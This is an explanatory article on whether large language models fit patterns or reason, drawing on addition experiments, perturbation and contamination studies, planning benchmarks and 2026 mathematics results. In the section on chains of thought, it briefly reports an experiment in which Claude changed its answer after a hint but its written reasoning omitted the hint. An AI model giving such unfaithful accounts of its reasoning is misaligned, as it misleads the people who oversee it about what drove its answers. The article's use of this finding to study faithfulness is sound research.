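# Fitting and Reasoning in Large Language Models

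## What fitting and reasoning mean in a language model

Fitting and reasoning are two accounts of how a large language model solves a problem. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Fitting means producing an answer by reusing patterns in the training data. Reasoning means reaching an answer through steps that each follow from the problem as stated, using a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases. Researchers disagree about which account describes the models, and some doubt that the two are distinct.

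Language models can solve hard problems, but how they do it is disputed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes researchers who accept that result but disagree about what produced it. *MemoReason* (2026), a set of test questions built to detect memorised answers, also treats it as an open question how much of the models' performance comes from abstract reasoning, pattern matching or remembered facts.

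### From predicted text to written steps

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to make the tokens that really came next in the training text more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum

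$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t-L},\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $L$ is the longest stretch of text the model can take in, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A model with this training and no other is a base model. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that nothing in this objective enforces logical consistency. Any logic in the output has to come from regularities in the text.

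Developers usually train the model further. For problems with checkable answers, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, software checks the results, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The attempts include a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers noticed in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics when a prompt led them to write such steps. A reasoning model has had further training, usually reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model.

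Written steps also let a model do more computation, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it performs the same number of sequential operations per token on easy and hard problems. Many procedures need more steps as the input grows. A model that writes down intermediate results can build on them, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. The paper cites an idealised analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal, which shows that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can simulate any computation that takes $t(n)$ steps if it may write $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$. The analysis shows what such a model could compute, but leaves open what training teaches it to compute.

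### What the training leaves behind

Training fits every large language model to data, including reasoning models, so pointing out that a model "only learned to predict text" does little to settle whether it can reason. The dispute is about what the training produced. The model may have stored specific items, such as the known answer to a test question, and reproducing one is called recall. It may have learned solution shapes that usually go with certain surface features of a problem, and applying one is called template matching, as when the word "remaining" triggers a subtraction. Recall and template matching both count as fitting. The model may instead have learned a general procedure, in which case a model fitted to data can reason.

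Nwadike and colleagues make similar distinctions using different terms. They use "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen and "comprehension" for association that survives a paraphrase. They define reasoning more narrowly than most, as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps.

Addition is a common test case because everyone knows the correct procedure, a reason *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) gives for studying it. A model could get 47 + 38 = 85 in at least three ways. It could store the whole table, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It could use a template that adds each column, plus one if the two digits immediately to the right add up to ten or more. Or it could use the carrying procedure, which works from right to left and passes every carry along.

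The template and the procedure give different answers for 467 + 338. The tens digits, 6 and 3, add up to only nine, so the template carries nothing into the hundreds column and produces 705. But the units column carries one into the tens, making ten, so one must also be carried into the hundreds, and the correct answer is 805. With random digits, the template gets 95.5% of two-digit sums right, 91% of three-digit sums, about 83% of five-digit sums and about 9% of fifty-digit sums.

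| | Familiar two-digit sums | Rare two-digit sums | Longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right | Wrong, unless the item happens to be in store | Almost always wrong |
| Template matching | Mostly right | As good as on familiar sums of the same shape | Accuracy falls with every added column |
| Carrying procedure | Right | Right | Right, if each step is reliable and there is room for all of them |

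Real models have not consistently matched one row of the table. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was given a few solved examples and then answered directly. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Its developers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17, so recall is unlikely to explain most of the correct answers, although they searched for only two ways of writing each sum. They also noticed errors such as a forgotten carry, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the computation. This is weaker evidence, because a template that ignores carries would produce the same errors.

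*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that arithmetic accuracy rose with how often the numbers occurred in the training data, most strongly for multiplication. A model that relied only on a carrying procedure should be equally accurate on rare and common numbers.

Fitting can nevertheless produce a procedure. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small model called NanoGPT did fairly poorly on sums of up to three digits when the training examples had the usual format. When the answer's digits were reversed, so that the units came first and each carry was available for the next column, the model learned the task perfectly from about 2,500 examples. There are a million such sums, so it cannot have stored them, and the template above would have reached only about 91%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023)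 tested models on sums one digit longer than any in their training. They did poorly when answering directly but almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), two non-transformer models with external memory trained on worked sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Those training examples spelled out the long-addition algorithm, so the result is little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

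Falling accuracy on longer sums does not prove that a model lacks a procedure for addition. A model that carries correctly but makes a mistake in one column out of a hundred will get only about 60% of fifty-digit sums right.

### A test in two directions

How a model solves a problem is rarely as easy to see as it is for addition, so researchers mostly study the model's answers. A perturbation test alters a problem in a known way and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In the basic version, the answer should change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

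Højer gives a related formal test. A model assigns probabilities $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ to continuations of a text $x$. For every rewording $t$ that preserves the logic of $x$, the distance between $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ and $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))$ should be at most some small $\epsilon$. Wherever a rule of inference leads from $x$ to a conclusion $y$, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For a perfect reasoner, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ would both be zero. Højer adds that even a good score would show only that the model's predictions are stable.

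In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems that a model had solved without writing any steps in at least one of ten attempts, because these are the cases where one would most suspect recall. They then either changed one number or paraphrased the question. When a number was changed in the English problems, the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, still gave the old answer 32% of the time without written steps and 20% of the time with them. On paraphrased English problems, its accuracy was 81% without steps and 99% with them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model remembers some answers but mostly recomputes.

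Neither half is conclusive alone. The number-change score only measures whether the model repeats the old answer, so a wrong new answer counts as a success. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so repeating it was correct in those cases. A model can also produce a new answer whenever the numbers change by putting them into a template, without understanding why the template applies.

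Paraphrasing a test item defeats only recall that depends on exact wording. A model can still solve the reworded item because it has trained on equivalents in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these equivalents semantic duplicates, meaning training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They trained Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data, on semantic duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test built from short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. Scores on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but this comparison is weak because the model was near chance on those puzzles.

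Passing both halves is better evidence because it rules out plain recall. The model could still be filling numbers into a template that works across different wordings. Ruling that out requires changing the structure of the problem.

### Contamination and unfamiliar problems

All such tests depend on what the model saw in training. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish leaked test items from a milder form of contamination, in which the model has seen a great many problems of the same type. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but may need only something like muscle memory for the 10,001st. A related practice, benchmaxxing, is tuning a model towards a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) without training on its test items.

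Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, mostly by looking for matching strings of words, but this catches few reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in one programming benchmark and about 76% of the problems in another. No single published filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

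A problem is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as length, format or combination of steps. A six-digit sum is out of distribution in length, but not in format, for a model trained on five-digit sums. Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own concern, that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar problems if they can include all common tasks in the training data. They grant that this could work in practice, but reply that it may still fall short of real generalisation.

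How much outsiders can check varies by model. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose parameters anyone can download. A commercial model is available only through its owner's service, and its weights and training data are undisclosed. An open model's training data may also be unpublished. The same team could search Olmo 3's training text but not that of Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, so it ran a controlled test, in which only the factor under study differs. The team trained two copies of the same model on the same 10,000 examples, except that semantic duplicates replaced 500 of the examples for one copy.

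### Right answers, sound processes and human thought

People who argue about reasoning often confuse whether an answer is right, whether the process that led to it was sound, and whether that process resembles human thought. Checking answers against a key tests the first but reveals almost nothing about the other two. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that for people to trust the models, the models must get the right answer for the right reason.

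To judge whether reasoning is sound, we need evidence about its steps, and a chain of thought is less direct evidence than it seems. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. A chain can have either property without the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to questions to test whether the chain of thought would mention them. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer from D to C after the hint was added, but its chain of thought didn't mention the hint.

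A model may also be reasoning when it writes no steps. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, attribute all of a model's correct direct answers to retrieved knowledge, and only the gain from written steps to reasoning. On a broad exam-style benchmark, one Qwen model scored 79.5% directly and 81.1% with steps, so this method attributes less than two points to reasoning. The method assumes that direct answers involve no reasoning. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on Olmo 3's internal activity and could read off the carries of a sum at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. So a direct answer may involve some working out. But when Dalton swapped the carry information inside the model, the answers did not reliably change to match, so the model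 may not have been using it.

Whether a model thinks like a human is a separate question from whether its procedures are sound. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares chains of thought to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. Either could be right without settling whether the procedures are sound. A pocket calculator carries digits correctly without thinking like a person, and people often answer from habit instead of working the answer out.

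### Where the views part

One view is that models only fit. Højer argues that what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the training data, and prefers to call it inference in the statistician's sense. Kambhampati leans toward this view, placing models between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Bubeck and others hold that models also learn to reason. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) defend a third view in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that fitting and reasoning are ends of one scale, and that a model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to choose the next token.

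These views lead to different predictions about how a model will perform when someone changes the names and numbers in a problem, alters a familiar-looking problem so that its usual solution no longer works, or makes a problem longer or rarer than those in training. They also differ on what a model can learn beyond its training data when those data are fully known, and on whether recall and reasoning use separate mechanisms inside the network. Defenders of the single scale reject the question of whether a model fits or reasons, and hold that an experiment can only show where on the scale a model falls for a given task.

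## The view that language models only fit patterns

People who hold that language models only fit patterns accept that the models get many hard problems right. They deny that a right answer shows that the model used a procedure that would also work on unfamiliar cases. Subbarao Kambhampati, François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell have made the best-known arguments for this view, though none of them now holds it without qualification.

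### Kambhampati on approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), a researcher in AI planning, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model, on this account, generates a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many sources and sometimes failing to reproduce any of them in full. This would explain why the output can look original and why it is often false. Kambhampati grants that spotting patterns is useful, but counts a shortcut as reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct.

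Much of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about restacking blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. Kambhampati's group made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the objects and actions but is logically identical. Conventional planning programs do equally well on both. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, report that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of 600 disguised ones.

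Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, called o1's performance "a quantum improvement", though still far from a perfect score. A month later, the group wrote in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner", whereas earlier models were approximate retrievers.

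By 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues had partly softened their position. They described the further training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". During reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answers, and the model learns to make better guesses. This works only if the original model sometimes gets a problem right, since otherwise there are no correct attempts to reinforce. They left open whether the resulting models go beyond retrieval.

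In 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval was still the working hypothesis, and that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm". On this view, each model has an "inference horizon", a limit, set by its training, on how many steps it can follow. The limit seems to be higher in newer models.

### Chollet on skill and learning

In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills, and used "intelligence" only for the latter. With enough training data, a developer can make a system reach almost any level of skill, so we can infer little about its intelligence from a high score unless we know how much training produced it.

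Chollet has harshly criticized the industry's reliance on language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprints his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (AGI is AI with general, human-like abilities). But he said this in 2024, before the first reasoning models. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's own test, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Chollet then wrote that o3, unlike earlier GPT models, could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

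The latest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, measures learning more directly. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to discover a game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people take on their first try. On a set of games held back from the public, the best score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

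Such a score is hard to explain if models can only repeat what they have practised. But it doesn't show how much practice GPT-6 Astra had on similar games, which we would need to know to judge its intelligence in Chollet's sense. The software around a model also matters. Zeng and colleagues built a program that makes a model write each game's rules as code, test the code against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this program and 95.35% with it, with no change to the model's parameters. Some of the gain may come from second attempts, because the team reran games that went badly and kept the better score.

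### Mitchell on performance and competence

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell complains that researchers seldom run the experiments that could show whether models only fit patterns, but she doesn't claim that they do. She distinguishes performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can perform well without competence, but will fail when the problem changes slightly.

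Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner, or when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading people's faces. Mitchell describes a similar case, an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When testers withheld the diagrams, it could still answer from the wording of the questions alone.

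Mitchell has changed her view of transfer, the use of a skill outside the area where a system learned it. About five years earlier, she had said that machines could not transfer their brilliance to new domains. Asked in an interview whether that was still true, she said that models "trained on everything" may not need to transfer anything, and that she did not know how to apply the idea to them, especially in mathematics. She considers combining two distant ideas into something that works to be creative, as the model behind the unit distance proof did. But she remains doubtful that language models can handle unfamiliar situations. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that this takes analogy and models of how the world works, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet.

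### The argument in three premises

The general argument for this view starts from the training objective, which rewards imitation and does not require a sound procedure. Kambhampati concludes that nothing about the training gives us reason to expect principled reasoning. But the objective does not determine how a model meets it. One way to predict the answers to sums is to learn to add, as the small NanoGPT model did from a few thousand examples. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble human text. One reply is that this training compiles reasoning into retrieval, but that describes where the ability came from, and what the training compiled could still be a general procedure.

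The next premise is that the training data are vast and mostly undisclosed, so a model's success on any question could come from having seen it in training. Kambhampati's example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may once have shown how a candidate thinks, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model is like a candidate who has read every list, and outsiders can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

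Possible exposure to the problems during training is a good reason to distrust high scores on public tests, but it doesn't show that exposure produced those scores. Exposure is least convincing as an explanation when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. No training text contained the unit distance proof, for example, though such a proof might still be a lucky combination of familiar parts. Mitchell recalls EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and relied on a person to pick out the interesting ones. She does not know how much of this applies to the new proofs. But if a model can reliably tell its good combinations from its bad ones, it is doing part of what the pattern-fitting view says it cannot do.

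The last premise is that errors follow a problem's familiarity more closely than its logical difficulty. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested this by renaming more and more of the terms in Blocksworld problems, which left the best solution to each problem unchanged. A language model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the usual names and 40.0% with every term renamed. It attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the situation when the terms were renamed.

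So familiarity matters even when difficulty is constant, though the experiment does not show that it matters more than difficulty. Difficulty clearly matters too, since Kambhampati and colleagues found that reasoning models still failed on larger Blocksworld problems with ordinary names. A solver that works step by step might also make more mistakes when it has to track meaningless names.

### Block's lookup machine

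In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of exposure, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by programmers. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and prints its next line. It could pass any test of conversation within that length. Yet Block judged it to have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking behind its replies. If Block is right, to establish that a system reasons we need to know how it produces its answers as well as how it behaves.

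The standard reply is that no physical system could store the table. If only ten words were sensible at each point in a conversation, there would be $10^{80}$ sensible conversations of 80 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block anticipated this reply and answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because the argument is about what intelligence is.

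Even a real language model with a trillion parameters cannot store a reply to everything people might type, so it must have compressed its training data into something more general. That rules out recall as a full explanation, but not template matching. The faulty addition template, which uses only the previous column to work out the carry, takes almost no storage, yet it produces an answer to every sum and gets most of the short ones right.

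### A harder renaming test

If models depended on familiar words, replacing all the names in a problem should ruin their performance. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested this in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, using 360 newly generated problems from eight planning domains. The paper now includes models from 2026. The problems were much harder than those in earlier studies, and some involved hundreds of blocks. In one version of the problems, they replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan.

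| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's results fit the view, but changing the names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's success does not seem to depend on recognising the domains behind the new names, though a defender of the view could argue that it does. Its chain of thought often identified four of the eight domains from their structure, for instance by recognising the puzzle game Sokoban. In the four it never identified, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under ordinary names. That is a loss of 5%, against about 7% in the domains it recognised. However, a chain of thought can leave out what a model relied on, so Gemini may have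 recognised more than it wrote.

Every language model in the table still did worse without the names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought on the disguised problems. Even so, these results are strong evidence against the claim that the best models plan mainly by matching familiar words.

### What could count against the view

A defender can still say that Gemini has learned abstract patterns of planning, but "pattern" may then mean anything. Suppose a model learned the carrying procedure and added numbers of any length without error. Worked sums in the training data follow that procedure, so by this definition the model would still only be fitting patterns. If an algorithm counts as a pattern, no result can contradict the view, and it predicts nothing.

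The term "retrieval" can also be applied so broadly that no result counts against it. In 2024 Kambhampati wrote that extra training on planning problems merely converts planning into retrieval from memory. If that holds no matter how well the trained model handles new problems, no trained system could count as planning. The renaming test was better because its results could count against the retrieval explanation. When o1 did fairly well on it, the group changed its description of the model, as it should have. The later account of compiled reasoning can be tested mainly through the inference horizon, since accuracy should break down beyond the lengths covered in training.

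A narrower version of the view avoids the problem. It holds that models have recall and template matching, but no procedure that works on cases unlike their training data. It makes several predictions:

1. Accuracy should fall when someone changes the names or numbers in a problem but keeps its logic, as in GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school mathematics problems.
2. When a small edit makes the usual solution to a well-known problem wrong, the model should often give the usual solution anyway.
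3. As problems get longer, accuracy should fall faster than a steady rate of slips per step would explain. Apple's 2025 puzzle study looked for a collapse of this kind.
4. When the training data are known, accuracy should depend on how many similar examples they contain, and should be close to chance where there are none.
5. Models should often do well even without information that the problem depends on, like the system that did not need the diagrams.
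6. Inside the network, researchers should find associations between surface features and answers, but no intermediate results that the answer depends on.

These predictions can hold for some models or tasks but not others. In planning, the first prediction held for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but very nearly failed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

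## The view that language models learn to reason

People who hold this view accept that language models often recall answers or apply templates. They claim that training has also given the models general procedures that work on problems unlike those in the training data. Their evidence comes from tasks with far more possible questions than a model could store and, since 2026, from proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

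### More sums than a model can store

There are $10^{10}$ whole numbers with up to ten digits, so there are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of them to add. Even if a model with a trillion parameters could store one whole sum in each parameter, which is a generous assumption, it could store the sums for only one pair in 100 million. Most of the pairs could not have appeared in its training data either, because 100 trillion tokens of nothing but sums, at ten tokens each, would cover at most one pair in ten million.

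If a model has stored the answers to $M$ of $N$ possible questions and is tested on questions drawn uniformly at random from the $N$, it can answer only about $M/N$ of them by recall. For ten-digit addition that fraction is practically zero, so a model that gets most of these sums right must be working them out.

A faulty method can also work out many correct answers. The template that takes a carry only from the column immediately to the right gets about 65% of random ten-digit sums right, and a version that looks back two columns gets about 96%. A tester needs either near-perfect scores or sums with long runs of carries to tell such templates from the full carrying procedure. In 3,827,164,955 + 6,172,835,045, the units add up to ten and every other column adds up to nine, so the carry runs the whole length of the sum and the answer is 10,000,000,000. The one-column template gives 9,999,999,900.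 A solver that gets every sum of this kind right must be using the full procedure, which follows each carry as far as it goes.

The programmer Simon Willison gave a model 169 arithmetic problems, some with very large numbers, and it got 167 right with one try at each. In one written solution, the model lined up two 13-digit numbers and added them from right to left, writing the 5 of a 15 and carrying the 1. The score alone would not rule out a template that looks back several columns, but the written steps follow the actual procedure for addition.

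The counting argument works only when the questions come at random from a huge set and a few templates can't cover them. Chess meets the first condition fairly well, since most games soon reach positions nobody has played before. The argument is weak for school word problems because, although their names and numbers can vary endlessly, they follow a small number of solution templates, which a model could easily store.

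### What written steps add

A chain of thought helps because a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from anywhere in the text, but it can use only what the layers below have computed. If every step of a problem depends on the one before, the model may run out of layers.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists the swaps that a conjuror makes. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position before. A model that answers immediately can save layers by combining swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on in parallel, then repeatedly merging the results in pairs. A hundred swaps need seven rounds of merging, and a million need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the model can perform. Complexity theorists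 generally believe that no cleverer method avoids this problem.

A model that can write out intermediate steps doesn't need such a shortcut. It writes down the ball's position after the first swap, and those tokens become part of its input. On the next pass it only has to apply one swap to a position it can read, so it can track a thousand swaps in a thousand easy steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about idealised transformers generalises this.

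Some problems that look sequential don't need the extra steps. A column in a sum receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to nine. A model could in principle check that condition for all columns at once, so it could add correctly while writing only the answer. Written working makes addition easier, but it seems to be essential for the cups once the list is long.

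Writing out steps also has a drawback, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. A model can reduce these errors by checking its work. For example, the 13-digit addition that Willison published begins with "Wait, let me redo this more carefully."

Experiments show that small models trained from scratch sometimes learn the right procedure. For the largest models, the most striking evidence comes from research mathematics, where a model has to discover the steps as well as follow them.

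### Open problems solved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results fully solve the problem and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9%. Of the results, 42% have a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, so the model's steps did not always follow. Leech and colleagues note, however, that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

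The most famous result came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge announced the result in four pages on a personal website and published a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean the same day. Because a professional mathematician took part, the result is less direct evidence of what a model can do alone.

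djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had fallen by early December. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Such numbers do not appear to come mainly from a skill at finding counterexamples, which could take little reasoning. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a fast program can generate and test candidates until one works. But djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The proportion in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372. Most of the AI results therefore needed an argument that covers every case.

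### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of the 2026 results settles how fast anyone can multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method for two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. One can cut a larger matrix into four blocks, apply the same trick to the blocks, and then apply it again inside each block. Doubling $n$ then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, which gives

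$$n^{\log_2 7} \approx n^{2.81}.$$

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. By 2024, researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models settled the question in two stages. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4 when the entries are complex numbers. The proof starts from how polynomial multiplication behaves in a theory Strassen developed. Human mathematicians quickly found their own versions. Rafael Pass gave an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By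 the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had given an explicit algorithm.

That left open whether a better method existed. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that there is no better method, so $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. For every $n$ of at least 2, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is at least 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

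The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin. One could then use it to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, and in which each node takes at most three bits as input. Repeating this enough times would make the network smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm exists.

This result is hard to explain as template matching. The best earlier lower bounds showed only that the work is at least a constant times $n^2$, for example $2.5n^2$, which does not rule out an exponent of 2. The model therefore had no published proof of a stronger bound to adapt. Many researchers also expected the exponent to be 2, so much of the text the model could have learned from pointed to the wrong answer.

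### What a new proof rules out

A model cannot recall a proof that did not exist when it was trained. A minor problem may stay on lists of open problems after an obscure paper has solved it, but that isn't credible for the Riemann hypothesis or the matrix exponent, which specialists had worked on for decades.

Simple template matching is also an unlikely explanation for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a template supplies a valid step 95% of the time. The whole proof would then be valid less than once in 28,000 attempts. A model that succeeds on 9% of a list of open problems must either get nearly every step right or correct the invalid ones.

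Software around the model could do some of that noticing. A system that runs many attempts and sends each one to a proof checker can discard the failures, so the model only needs to guess well fairly often. The October results seem not to have involved a huge search of this kind. According to OpenAI, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which they say rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results. But OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how often the model went wrong along the way or how much a checker helped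 it.

Proofs are still better evidence of reasoning than final answers, because a proof contains the steps, and Lean accepts it only if each one follows. Checking a proof doesn't reveal how the model found it. The search may have involved a lot of trial and error, as it does for people.

None of this rules out the possibility that a model has learned thousands of proof techniques from published papers and become very good at combining them, but can't invent new ones.

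### Using a method and inventing one

The search for unusual elliptic curves is a good example of success with a borrowed method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. One can usually construct a third solution from two solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions, by drawing a line through them and finding where it meets the curve again. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

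In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. This took days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, while the last advance by people had taken 18 years (Spektrum, *Zahlentheorie*). In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon. The record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent solutions, so anyone with the right software can check the result.

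Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column covered the race in November under a headline about "AI's current limits". AI made the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 much faster, but their main idea came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks have a limit is still an open question, and settling it would probably take a new idea.

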